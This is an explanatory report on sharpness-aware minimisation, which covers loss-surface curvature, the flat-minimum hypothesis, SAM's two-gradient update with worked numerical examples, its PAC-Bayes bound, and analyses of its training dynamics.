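# Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) and how it differs from exploration-based optimizers

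## Loss surfaces, flat minima and generalisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a method for training neural networks. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its errors on the training examples are small. SAM also aims to keep those errors small when the weights shift a little, even in the direction that increases the errors most. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues introduced the method in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2021) because earlier studies had linked weights with this property to better performance on new data.

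Other training methods often reach similarly flat minima through noise, large steps or averaging, without measuring sharpness. This report calls them "exploration-based optimizers", although they are not an established class. Both approaches treat the training loss as a surface and rely on the disputed claim that its flatter minima generalise better.

### Training a network

A loss function measures how wrong the network's output is on one example. The training loss is the average over the training examples. With the data fixed, the training loss depends only on the weights, so it forms a surface where each setting of the weights is a location and the loss there is the height. The test loss is the same average over examples kept out of training. Generalisation is how well a trained model does on unseen data, and the generalisation gap is how much worse it does there than on the training set.

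Gradient descent lowers the training loss in small steps. The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Each step subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a number called the learning rate, from the weights. A low learning rate makes training slow, and one that is too high makes the steps overshoot. Practitioners often start with a high rate and lower it in a final phase called annealing.

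A gradient over the whole training set is expensive, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a minibatch B, a small random sample of the examples:

w_new = w − η · (1/|B|) · Σ ∇L_i(w), summed over the examples i in B

Here w is the vector of weights, η the learning rate and L_i the loss on example i. The estimate is right on average but noisy. In *Train longer, generalize better*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) derived that the variance of a step scales roughly with η²/|B|, so doubling the learning rate quadruples the variance and doubling the batch size halves it.

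Most training recipes also use momentum and weight decay. Momentum adds part of the previous step to the next, which Hoffer and colleagues compare to the inertia of a moving particle. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each step, so a weight stays large only if the gradient keeps restoring it.

### Many minima with the same training loss

Modern networks are usually overparameterised, meaning they have far more weights than they need to fit the training set. Suppose a model predicts w₁a + w₂b from two inputs a and b, and its only training example has a = b = 1 and a target of 2. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit that example exactly, so they all have zero training loss. But on a new input with a = 1 and b = 0, the weights (1, 1) predict 1 and the weights (2, 0) predict 2.

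Soudry and Carmon (2016), in *No bad local minima*, proved for a class of multilayer networks that, under mild overparameterisation, the training error is zero at every local minimum where the loss is differentiable. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that a perfect fit to the training data does not guarantee generalisation. They gave random labels to the images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained standard networks without changing the settings. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, but their test error was 90%, the rate expected from guessing.

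A network trained on correct labels can still reach a minimum that generalises poorly. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) trained ResNet18, a common image network, on randomly labelled copies of the CIFAR-10 images, and then on the true labels with plain SGD. It reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 56.0% on the test set. From an ordinary random start, the same network also reached 100% on the training set, but 84.8% on the test set. With weight decay and augmentation (altered copies of the training images), test accuracy was nearly the same, at 94.2% after random-label training and 94.7% without it. The minimum that a run reaches therefore depends on its starting point and the rest of the training setup, and the training loss does not show how well that minimum generalises. Why training usually reaches one that generalises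 well is still an open question, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) restates for current networks.

### Curvature in a two-weight example

Flatness is one candidate for what separates the good minima from the bad. Making it precise takes the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes curvature in every direction. Take a model with two weights, x and y, and the training loss

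L = (10x² + y²)/2

The minimum is at x = y = 0, where the loss is zero. The Hessian is diagonal, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, 10 and 1, which are the curvatures along the x and y axes. The top eigenvalue, 10, is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most sharply. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, 11.

A step of 0.1 from the minimum along x, where the curvature is 10, raises the loss by 10 × 0.1²/2 = 0.05. The same step along y, where the curvature is 1, raises it by 0.005. The average rise over all directions is the trace of the Hessian times 0.1², divided by twice the number of weights, which is 11 × 0.1²/(2 × 2) = 0.0275. For a small step of fixed length, the Hessian's top eigenvalue therefore determines the largest rise in loss, and its trace determines the average rise.

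Sharpness is how much the training loss can rise when the weights move a small distance. Near a minimum, the largest rise within a distance r is about r²/2 times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Some researchers instead define sharpness by the Hessian's trace or other averages, so a claim about sharpness is hard to interpret without knowing which measure it uses. A flat region is a set of neighbouring weights with similarly low loss.

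The Hessian of a real network is too big to write down, since a million weights would give it a trillion entries. *PyHessian* (Yao et al., 2019) introduced a tool that estimates the Hessian's top eigenvalue and trace from its products with chosen vectors, which software can compute without the full matrix. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian makes the direction of steepest curvature dominate. In the example, (1, 1) becomes (10, 1) and then (100, 1). To estimate the trace, the tool averages vᵀHv over many vectors v whose entries are randomly +1 or −1. In the example, every such vector gives 10 + 1 = 11.

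*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) estimated the spread of Hessian eigenvalues in large language models with up to 100 billion parameters. All of these curvature measures depend on how the weights are scaled, even when rescaling leaves the network's outputs unchanged. This is a serious objection to drawing strong conclusions from raw curvature.

### The flat-minimum hypothesis

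The hypothesis is that minima in flat regions generalise better. The usual intuition is that the training and test surfaces differ slightly, because they average over different examples, and that a small shift raises the loss less where the surface is flat. Suppose the test surface is a copy of the training surface shifted by 0.1. Weights at the training minimum are then 0.1 away from the test minimum. In the two-weight example, this raises the test loss by 0.05 if the shift is along x and by only 0.005 if it is along y. With a curvature of 100 along x, the increase would be 0.5. The test surface need not be a shifted copy of the training surface, so this argument doesn't prove the hypothesis.

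The idea is older than deep learning. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) applied to networks the information-theoretic principle that the best model is the one that takes the fewest bits to describe together with its errors. *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1994) connected this principle to flatness. At a sharp minimum the weights need many digits, because a small rounding error raises the loss. If a loss of 0.005 is acceptable in the example above, and only one variable changes at a time, x may be off by about 0.032 and y by 0.1. Weights that need fewer digits have a shorter description, so by this principle the model is simpler and should overfit less.

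They also turned the argument into an algorithm. They considered the largest box around the current weights within which the error stayed under a set tolerance, and added a term to the training loss that falls as the box grows. They further required the permitted shift in each weight to have an equal effect on the output. In one test they trained networks, tiny by later standards, on 200 noisy points, where no classifier could get below 9.27% error. Ten conventionally trained networks ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that minimum, and ten trained with the new method ended at most 0.25 points above it.

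A more recent form of the argument concerns volume. A minimum that is twice as flat along each of N weights fills 2^N times as much of the space, so training is far more likely to land in it. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) tested this on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Networks that had also trained on mislabelled examples generalised badly and generally sat in smaller minima, as the argument predicts. The paper also examined networks trained on a larger amount of correctly labelled data, measuring their minima on the loss surface of a small dataset. These minima were also smaller and sharper than those found by training on the small dataset alone, but the networks generalised much better, so the flattest minimum on a given surface need not be the best one.

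### Large batches and sharp minima

Interest in flatness revived in 2016 because large batches, which let engineers spread training over many processors, seemed to hurt test accuracy. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks on image and speech data, first with batches of 256 examples and then with batches containing a tenth of the training set. Training accuracy was above 98% with both batch sizes, but test accuracy was 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points lower with the large batches for all six networks.

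They measured sharpness as the largest rise in training loss they could find inside a small box around the final weights. With the larger of their two boxes, sharpness was roughly 9 to 220 times higher after large-batch training than after small-batch training. Around the large-batch minima, the loss rose sharply only in a small part of the space, about 5% of it in their example.

Keskar and colleagues proposed that small-batch gradients are noisy enough to push the weights out of sharp minima but not flat ones. To investigate this, they saved the weights after each of 100 epochs (passes through the training data) of small-batch training, then continued training from each save with large batches. Early saves led to sharp minima and poor accuracy, while later ones led to flatter minima and good accuracy. They inferred that the small-batch run had finished an "exploration phase" by the time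 of the later saves.

This is suggestive, but changing the batch size alters more than sharpness. In the paper's appendix, large-batch training with augmented images beat small-batch training on two of four image networks and trailed by about 1.5 points or less on the others, even though the large-batch minima were still sharp.

Hoffer and colleagues attributed the generalisation gap in large-batch training to the smaller number of updates. For a fixed number of epochs, a batch ten times larger means a tenth as many steps. When they gave large-batch runs as many steps as small-batch ones, raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size and adjusted the normalisation layers, the gap disappeared. Flatness still had a role in their account, because the distance that the weights travel grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so reaching a wide minimum takes many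 steps. According to *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), work on batch size in large-scale pretraining has since turned to training efficiency and scaling laws.

### Forty measures compared

If flatness matters, it should predict generalisation better than rival measures. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They computed 40 measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks (a standard design for images) that varied in seven settings, such as batch size, depth and weight decay. They trained every network until its loss reached about 0.01, so differences in fit could explain little of the difference in generalisation.

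They scored each measure with Kendall's τ, which compares networks two at a time. τ is 1 if the measure always ranks the two networks in the same order as their generalisation gaps, 0 if it does so only as often as chance, and −1 if it always reverses the order.

| Measure | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.48 |
| Path norm, a measure of weight size along the network's connections | 0.37 |
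| Number of parameters | −0.18 |
| Spectral bound, based on how much each layer can stretch its input | −0.54 |

A τ of 0.48 means that about three in four pairs are in the right order. Sharpness measures did best overall, though Jiang and colleagues cautioned that they had studied only fairly small image classifiers on two datasets.

In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) objected to the averaging because a high average can hide complete failures. They argued that a good theory should hold up under every kind of change to the training set-up. They tested 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of experiments. Under at least one kind of change, each measure predicted the wrong direction of change in generalisation every time, so by this worst-case standard none did better than chance. When SAM appeared, sharpness was therefore a promising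 but unreliable correlate of generalisation. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) later added to the doubts in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, which found that sharper minima can coincide with better generalisation.

### Two ways to reach a flat region

One strategy is to compute a sharpness term and minimise it along with the loss. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's box was an early example. Keskar and colleagues considered minimising the highest loss within a small distance of the weights, but dropped the idea because each step would have required too much computation. SAM has nearly the same objective but uses an approximation that needs only one extra gradient per step.

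The alternative is to leave the loss unchanged and move the weights in a way that takes them out of sharp regions. The two-weight example shows how a large learning rate can do this. Gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − 10η and y by 1 − η at each step. At η = 0.25 those factors are −1.5 and 0.75, so y approaches the minimum while x overshoots it and lands further away each time. At this learning rate, the weights can settle only where the curvature is below 8 in every direction, and this requires no measurement of the curvature.

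## The SAM objective and its two-gradient update

To make SAM cheap enough to use at every training step, Foret and colleagues simplified its objective twice.

### The objective

If L(w) is the training loss at weights w, the full objective is:

minimise over w: max L(w + e) + λ‖w‖², where the maximum is over all e with ‖e‖ ≤ ρ

Here e is a perturbation, a small change to all the weights at once. Its length ‖e‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is at most ρ, the perturbation radius. The last term is weight decay, with strength λ.

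Adding and subtracting L(w) splits the maximum into two parts:

max L(w + e) = L(w) + [max L(w + e) − L(w)]

The part in brackets is the worst-case sharpness, the largest rise in training loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. SAM therefore minimises the training loss plus the sharpness. The sharpness has no coefficient, so ρ alone sets how much it counts, and at ρ = 0 the objective reduces to ordinary training.

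The radius ρ limits the length of the perturbation to the whole weight vector, so in a network with a million weights, a perturbation of length 0.05 changes a typical weight by only about 0.00005. Foret and colleagues chose ρ from six values between 0.01 and 0.5, using a tenth of the training set for validation, and found that 0.05 was a solid default.

### From a maximum to a gradient

An exact search for the maximum at every step would cost too much. Over a short distance, however, the loss surface is close to a sloping plane:

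L(w + e) ≈ L(w) + g · e

Here g is the gradient at w, and g · e is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For a perturbation of fixed length, that sum is largest when e points the same way as g. The approximate worst case is then

e = ρ · g/‖g‖

which is the gradient rescaled to length ρ. The plane rises by ρ‖g‖ over that distance.

SAM now needs the derivative of L(w + e) with respect to w. The perturbation e itself depends on w, since moving the weights changes the gradient that sets its direction. The chain rule therefore gives the gradient of the loss at w + e plus a term for how e changes with w, and this extra term contains the Hessian. Software can compute it from products of the Hessian with vectors, but that takes more time, so Foret and colleagues dropped it. What remains is

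g_SAM = ∇L(w + e), with e held fixed

One training step with SGD as the base optimizer then runs as follows:

1. Draw a minibatch of examples.
2. Compute the gradient g of the minibatch loss at the current weights w.
3. Compute the perturbation e = ρ · g/‖g‖.
4. Compute the gradient g_SAM of the same minibatch's loss at w + e.
5. Return to w and update it: w_new = w − η · g_SAM, where η is the learning rate.

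SAM moves to w + e only to compute a gradient, then updates the original weights. Steps 2 and 4 each need a full gradient computation, so a SAM step takes about twice as much computation as an SGD step. To compensate, Foret and colleagues allowed their comparison runs without SAM up to twice as many epochs.

The derivation defines the maximum using the loss on the whole training set, but the algorithm computes a separate perturbation for each minibatch. When several processors share a minibatch, each can perturb the weights using only its own part of the data. Computing perturbations on these smaller sets of data affects the results.

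Dividing by ‖g‖ matters less. In *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) compared the standard perturbation with one proportional to the gradient. On CIFAR-10, the test error was 3.94% with the division, 4.15% without it, and 4.75% without SAM. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes, the two versions of SAM had nearly identical test error. The two versions needed different values of ρ.

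### One step with numbers

The earlier two-weight surface, L = (10x² + y²)/2, shows what the second gradient adds. Take x = 0.1, y = 1, ρ = 0.05 and a learning rate of 0.05. The gradient is (10x, y) = (1, 1), with length √2 ≈ 1.414.

| Quantity | Along x (curvature 10) | Along y (curvature 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Current weights | 0.1 | 1 |
| Gradient at the current weights | 1 | 1 |
| Perturbation | 0.0354 | 0.0354 |
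| Perturbed weights | 0.1354 | 1.0354 |
| Gradient at the perturbed weights | 1.354 | 1.035 |
| Weights after the SAM step | 0.0323 | 0.9482 |
| Weights after a plain SGD step | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The plain gradient is equally large along both axes. SAM's gradient is 35% larger than that along the sharp axis and 3.5% larger along the flat one, because the same small move changes the gradient ten times as much along x, where the curvature is higher, as along y. SAM gets this curvature information from gradients at two points, without computing the Hessian.

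On a surface like this one, the push along an axis with curvature c grows by a factor of 1 + ρc/‖g‖. Because the gradient's length is in the denominator, the effect strengthens as the weights approach a minimum and the gradient shrinks. If the gradient had length 0.1 instead of 1.414, the push along x would grow by 500%.

The Hessian in this example is the same everywhere, so SAM has no flatter region to find and only descends the sharp axis faster. Finding flatter regions requires a surface whose curvature varies.

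Researchers disagree about how much SAM responds to curvature. The loss is about 0.0776 higher at the perturbed weights than at the starting point, with the slope contributing 0.0707 (ρ‖g‖) and the curvature only 0.0069. In *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the same expansion to argue that SAM mostly penalises the gradient norm, and that curvature matters only late in training, when gradients are small. They propose a variant that shrinks the radius where the gradient is large, so that the slope always raises the loss by the same amount.

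The objection is partly right. The gradient is zero at any exact minimum, so a penalty on its length is zero at sharp and flat minima alike. Away from a minimum, though, penalising the gradient's length brings in curvature, because the derivative of ρ‖g‖ is ρHg/‖g‖, where H is the Hessian. In the example, this derivative is (0.354, 0.035), which is exactly what SAM adds to the gradient.

### How close one step comes to the worst case

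In this simple example, the true worst case within a distance of 0.05 is easy to calculate. It is the perturbation (0.040, 0.030), which leans towards the sharp axis and raises the loss by 0.0785. SAM's perturbation raises the loss by 0.0776, about 99% as much.

SAM's perturbation can do much worse near a minimum. At x = 0 and y = 0.01, the gradient points along y, so SAM climbs the flatter axis and finds a rise of 0.00175. A move of the same length along x would raise the loss by 0.0125, about seven times as much. *Gradient-Energy Guided Block-Wise Perturbations for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) makes the general point that SAM's perturbation is the best one on a sloping plane, but usually not on a curved surface.

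Foret and colleagues tested whether a more thorough search would help by training a WideResNet, a widened version of a standard image network, with up to five uphill steps before computing the final gradient. At the end of CIFAR-10 training, the estimated rise in training error was 0.17 percentage points with one uphill step and 2.26 with five, but the test error was 2.77% in both cases. On CIFAR-100, the extra steps lowered test error slightly, from 16.72% to 16.60%.

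Andriushchenko and Flammarion found much the same with a ten-step search. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the best value of ρ from 0.1 to 0.05 without noticeably improving the test error. SAM's benefit therefore does not seem to come from estimating the worst case accurately.

The usual explanation of the update also has a gap. Lowering the loss at w + e would be a natural way to reduce the maximum, but SAM applies the gradient from w + e at w. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, point out that this need not lower the highest loss nearby. A gradient from a very distant point, for instance, would give almost no information about the loss surface around w.

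Their explanation is that the second gradient, when applied at w, points closer to the worst nearby point than the first gradient does, so a step in the opposite direction leads more directly away from that point. The worked example fits this explanation. The first gradient is at 45° to the x axis, the second is at 37°, and the true worst case is at 36°.

Chen and Zhou saw the same pattern in slices of a ResNet-18's loss surface during training. They also proved a version of it for surfaces that curve upwards in every direction, provided one compares losses far enough from w. The second gradient was still often inaccurate, and its accuracy varied widely during training.

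They suggest that extra uphill steps help less than hoped because the path bends. The last gradient may point towards high loss from where it was computed, but not from w. Their evidence for this is more limited, since it comes mainly from simulations on a two-weight test function.

### The Hessian term that SAM leaves out

The full derivative of L(w + e) adds this term to SAM's gradient:

(ρ/‖g‖) · H · (the part of g_SAM perpendicular to g)

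In the worked step it equals about (0.056, −0.006), so keeping it would change the gradient from (1.354, 1.035) to (1.410, 1.030). The term is small because the two gradients are nearly parallel, so the perpendicular part is small. For small ρ its size is proportional to ρ²/‖g‖, so it matters little early in training and more as the gradient shrinks.

Foret and colleagues observed this pattern when they trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without the term. The two updates pointed in almost the same direction for the first half of training, but their directions differed more near convergence. The network trained without the term had the lower test error. They called the reason "quite unclear" and asked for further work, since this was one small experiment.

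Two later papers offer possible reasons. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, showed that following the full derivative near a minimum optimises the wrong quantity. It lowers the loss at the end of one uphill step, which can be low merely because the step climbs a gentle slope. At x = 0, y = 0.01, for example, the loss rises very little along the gradient, although the surface is sharp along x.

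They proved that, among minima with equal training loss, this objective favours those whose smallest non-zero curvature is low. They illustrated the difference on a four-weight surface with a valley of zero-loss points along which two curvatures varied. Gradient descent with the full derivative settled where the smaller curvature was lowest, while SAM, which omits the Hessian term, settled where the larger one was lowest. SAM's result is closer to what its designers intended.

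Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, point to a practical difficulty with Hessians. They trained networks on the loss plus ρ‖g‖, which approximates SAM's objective when ρ is small. The update for this approximation contains an explicit product with the Hessian. They compared two activation functions, which networks apply between layers. ReLU turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it has a kink at zero. GELU is a smooth alternative.

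Without the penalty, GELU and ReLU networks both reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. As the penalty grew to ρ = 0.1, accuracy rose with GELU and fell with ReLU, while SAM worked with both. ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, so a Hessian computed at one point doesn't include the effect of crossing it. SAM takes a finite step that can cross the kink, so its gradient can reflect the change in slope.

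This could explain Foret and colleagues' result, because WideResNets normally use ReLU. But Dauphin and colleagues tested a gradient penalty, not the omitted term, so the link is only plausible.

### The generalisation bound

The case for minimising sharpness directly rested on more than its correlation with generalisation. Foret and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the population loss L_D, the expected loss over all the data that the model might meet. For a training set of n examples and a network with k weights, they showed that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

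L_D(w) ≤ max L(w + e) + h(‖w‖²/ρ²), where the maximum is over all e with ‖e‖ ≤ ρ

and where h is approximately

√{ [k · log(1 + (‖w‖²/ρ²)(1 + √(log n / k))²) + 4 · log(n/δ)] / (n − 1) }

with some smaller terms left out. The maximum is SAM's objective before weight decay, and h grows with the size of the weights.

The proof uses PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average loss of weights drawn at random from a distribution. The bound is tighter when that distribution stays close to another one, the prior, which one must fix before seeing the training data. Foret and colleagues drew weights from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution around the trained weights and used a Gaussian around zero as the prior. Large weights put the two far apart, and wide Gaussians overlap more, which is why h depends on ‖w‖²/ρ². This gives

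average of L_D(w + e) ≤ average of L(w + e) + a term similar to h

where e is now random Gaussian noise. Both sides concern averages over noisy copies of the network. The theorem concerns one set of weights and a maximum, so the proof needs two more steps.

For the left-hand side, Foret and colleagues assume that L_D(w) is no higher than the average of L_D(w + e), meaning that adding random noise to the weights does not improve the model's expected performance on new data. They expect this to hold for the final weights of a training run, but not for every w. For small noise, this means the population loss must curve upwards on average, as it does at a minimum.

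On the right-hand side of the inequality, the proof sets the noise level so that the noise e is shorter than ρ with probability at least 1 − 1/√n. When it is, the loss at w + e cannot exceed the maximum loss within radius ρ of w. The remaining cases add at most 1/√n to the average, because the proof assumes the loss lies between 0 and 1. The average loss over the noise is therefore at most the maximum loss within the radius plus 1/√n.

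### What the bound can justify

The bound is too loose to give a useful numerical guarantee for modern networks. As shown in the proof, its right-hand side exceeds 1 whenever ‖w‖² is greater than ρ²(exp(4n/k) − 1), so it places no limit on a loss that already lies between 0 and 1. With 50,000 training examples, ten million weights and ρ = 0.05, this happens once the norm of the weight vector exceeds about 0.007, and the norm for a trained network is far larger.

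A vacuous bound can still suggest a useful quantity to minimise, and Foret and colleagues described SAM's objective as "inspired by" the terms of theirs. They replaced h with ordinary weight decay, λ‖w‖², because the exact form of h depends heavily on the details of the proof.

In the theorem, a larger ρ raises the maximum but lowers h, so there is a radius that makes the bound tightest. The weight decay term that replaces h does not depend on ρ, so the new objective is always lowest at ρ = 0. The theory therefore no longer determines how large the radius should be, or even whether it should be above zero, and practitioners have to choose it by validation.

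The move from an average to a maximum is a bigger problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion call it "post hoc" because the bound is derived for random perturbations, and substituting the worst case only loosens it. Wen and colleagues likewise conclude that the theory motivates minimising the average rise in loss rather than the maximum. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017), Behnam Neyshabur, later one of SAM's authors, had already advocated expected sharpness within the PAC-Bayes framework over the worst-case measure of Keskar and colleagues.

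A bound that uses the maximum rise in loss within a distance ρ can be much looser than one that uses the average. Suppose a network with a million weights sits at a minimum with curvature 10 in one direction and none in the others. The largest rise within ρ is 5ρ², but the average rise over random directions of that length is a million times smaller. This minimum counts as sharp under the first bound, although random noise would hardly change the loss.

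Later work has tied the bound more closely to curvature but kept this step. *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) proves a version that contains the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, using the same assumption about the population loss and again starting from Gaussian noise. The average rise in loss under this noise depends on the Hessian's trace, which is at most k times the top eigenvalue, so the bound can be written in terms of that eigenvalue.

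### Random against worst-case perturbations

The tighter form of the bound contains random perturbations, so if the bound explained SAM's success, these should work at least as well as worst-case ones. They also require no extra gradient. Foret and colleagues replaced SAM's perturbation with a random vector of fixed length when training a WideResNet on CIFAR-10. SAM's version gave higher test accuracy.

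Andriushchenko and Flammarion made a fuller comparison, training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a larger ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 with batches of 128. They compared four ways of choosing the point at which to take the gradient:

- the current weights, as in ordinary training;
- the current weights plus a random perturbation;
- a worst-case perturbation meant to represent the whole training set;
- a worst-case perturbation for the same 128 examples that supply the final gradient, as in standard SAM.

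Standard SAM was the only method that improved generalisation substantially. Random perturbations and the perturbation meant for the whole training set helped only marginally.

The bound is tightest when it uses random noise, looser when it uses a maximum over the whole training set, and loosest when it uses a separate maximum for every minibatch. The method with the loosest bound generalised best, which is the reverse of what the bound would predict. Andriushchenko and Flammarion concluded that the bound cannot explain why SAM works, and their comparison supports that conclusion well.

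The experiment is weaker evidence about perturbations for the whole training set. Computing a full gradient at every step would have been very slow, so the uphill step used a different minibatch of 128 examples, whose gradient is only a noisy estimate of the full one. The experiment shows most clearly that the perturbation has to suit the examples used to compute the final gradient.

In a space of millions of dimensions, a random vector has only a small component along the few sharp directions, so it raises the loss far less than a SAM perturbation of the same length. Random noise might therefore just need to be larger to have a comparable effect.

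Dauphin and colleagues tested random noise at a range of strengths on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and it brought little improvement in accuracy. Directly penalising the trace of the Hessian, which small random noise penalises on average, also brought little improvement. A poor choice of noise strength therefore does not fully explain why random noise failed.

A narrower penalty, on only the trace of the Gauss-Newton matrix, did raise ImageNet accuracy by 1.6%. The Gauss-Newton matrix is one of two matrices that sum to the Hessian of a network's loss. It is the curvature that would remain if the network's output changed linearly with its weights, and the other matrix comes from the output's nonlinearity in the weights. Since a trace measures average curvature, the failure of random noise does not prove that a useful penalty has to target the worst case.

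## What the update does to curvature during training

SAM computes two gradients per step and no second derivatives, yet it tends to finish at points where the loss has lower curvature than where SGD finishes. This is partly because SAM minimises the loss at perturbed weights, and partly because it keeps moving near the bottom of a valley after plain gradient descent has stopped.

### The perturbed loss

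With g as the gradient at the current weights and H as the Hessian, the loss at SAM's perturbed point is approximately

L(w + e) ≈ L(w) + ρ‖g‖ + (ρ²/2) · gᵀHg/‖g‖²

The last fraction is the curvature along the gradient. While gradients are large, the middle term outweighs the last one, so the expression is approximately L + ρ‖∇L‖, a common shorthand for what SAM minimises.

Wen and colleagues point out that the gradient is zero at both sharp and flat minima, so the middle term cannot bias SAM toward either kind. That bias depends on the much smaller curvature term and on the gradient's direction when the weights are close to the bottom of a valley.

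### A valley with two weights

The smallest useful example is a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn, a and b. With an input of 1 and a target of 1, its loss is

L = (ab − 1)²/2

Every point with ab = 1 has zero loss, so the minima form a curve. At each minimum, the Hessian has an eigenvalue of 0 along the curve and one of a² + b² perpendicular to it. The top eigenvalue is 4.25 at (2, 0.5) and 2 at (1, 1), the flattest minimum with positive weights. On the curve, a² − b² measures how far the weights are from that flattest point.

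The gradient is (ab − 1) · (b, a). Each step of plain gradient descent multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 1)², which is almost exactly 1 near the minima, where ab = 1. The table compares one plain step with one SAM step from (2, 0.55), where a² − b² is 3.6975. Both steps use a learning rate of 0.1, and the SAM step uses a perturbation radius of 0.1.

| Quantity | Plain step | SAM step |
|---|---|---|
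| Point where the final gradient is taken | (2, 0.55) | (2.027, 0.646) |
| ab − 1 at that point | 0.100 | 0.310 |
| Gradient | (0.055, 0.200) | (0.200, 0.628) |
| Weights after the step | (1.995, 0.530) | (1.980, 0.487) |
| a² − b² after the step | 3.697 | 3.683 |

The perturbation raises b by 0.096 and a by only 0.027. The gradient for a is proportional to b, and the gradient for b is proportional to a, so the perturbation increases the gradient for a by a larger factor. The ratio of a's gradient to b's is 0.32 under SAM, against 0.275 for the plain gradient. SAM therefore reduces the larger weight, a, by more relative to b than a plain gradient step would.

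One step changes little, but the drift continues. Plain gradient descent soon reaches the floor, where its gradient vanishes, and a² − b² stays at about 3.697. SAM's perturbation always has length ρ, so even from a point very close to the floor it reaches a place where ab − 1 is about 0.2 in size and the gradient is substantial. To first order in the learning rate, one SAM step changes a² − b² by

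−2ηρ(a² − b²) · (|ab − 1|/√(a² + b²) + ρ)

The first term in the brackets comes from the penalty on the gradient's length and is zero on the floor. The second comes from the curvature term and remains. If the weights cross to the side where ab is below 1, the perturbation changes direction and the error at the perturbed point changes sign. These two reversals cancel, so the weights drift towards a = b on either side of the floor.

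The gradient-length part accounts for 0.0036 of the total fall of 0.0146 in the step above, and the curvature part accounts for 0.0074. Nearly all of the rest comes from the finite size of the step. Repeating the update halves a² − b² in roughly 250 steps, lowering the top eigenvalue from about 4.2 to about 2.7.

### Bouncing across the valley

The SAM step in the table also overshot the floor, taking ab from 1.1 to 0.965. Bartlett, Long and Bousquet (2022), in *The Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, proved that on a bowl-shaped quadratic surface SAM goes on doing this indefinitely. Their result holds for almost every random starting point, provided the learning rate is below 1/(2λ), where λ is the top eigenvalue. SAM ends up jumping between two points on opposite sides of the minimum, along the direction of steepest curvature. Each is at a distance from the minimum of

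ηρλ/(2 − ηλ)

On the earlier surface L = (10x² + y²)/2, with ρ = 0.05 and a learning rate of 0.04, this distance is 0.0125. From x = 0.0125 and y = 0, the perturbation moves x to 0.0625, where the gradient is 0.625. The step is 0.04 × 0.625 = 0.025, so SAM lands at x = −0.0125, and the next step returns it to x = 0.0125.

The bouncing lasts only along the steepest direction, x, because the threshold for shrinking depends on curvature. The gradient's component along an axis with curvature c shrinks whenever the whole gradient is longer than ηρc²/(2 − ηc), which is 0.125 for x and about 0.001 for y. The bouncing along x keeps the gradient's length at 0.125, far above the threshold for y, so the movement along y dies out.

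This alignment corrects a weakness in SAM's perturbation. At x = 0 and y = 0.01, SAM perturbs along the flatter axis and misses the steep one. But if x is even slightly nonzero, x grows until it dominates, and the perturbation then points in the steepest direction.

Bartlett and colleagues split SAM's update on a surface with varying curvature into a large component that bounces across the valley and a small one that moves along it. The small component acts like gradient descent on the top eigenvalue of the Hessian. It depends on a third derivative of the loss, the rate at which the largest curvature changes across the surface, which SAM obtains from only two gradients. Plain gradient descent can bounce in a similar way at high learning rates, a regime called the edge of stability, but SAM does so at low learning rates too.

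### Top eigenvalue or trace

Wen and colleagues analysed SAM's path to the minima and along them. They assumed that the minima form a smooth connected surface, that the top eigenvalue is strictly larger than the next one, and that both the learning rate and ρ are very small. Under these assumptions, SAM first behaves like ordinary gradient descent until it is close to this surface. It then moves along the surface in the direction that lowers the top eigenvalue fastest.

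The second phase is slow. It takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηρ²), with a constant that depends on the surface. For a learning rate η of 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, this is 4,000 steps before multiplying by the constant. The two-weight valley has the same scaling because the drift along its floor shrinks a² − b² by a fraction of about 2ηρ² per step.

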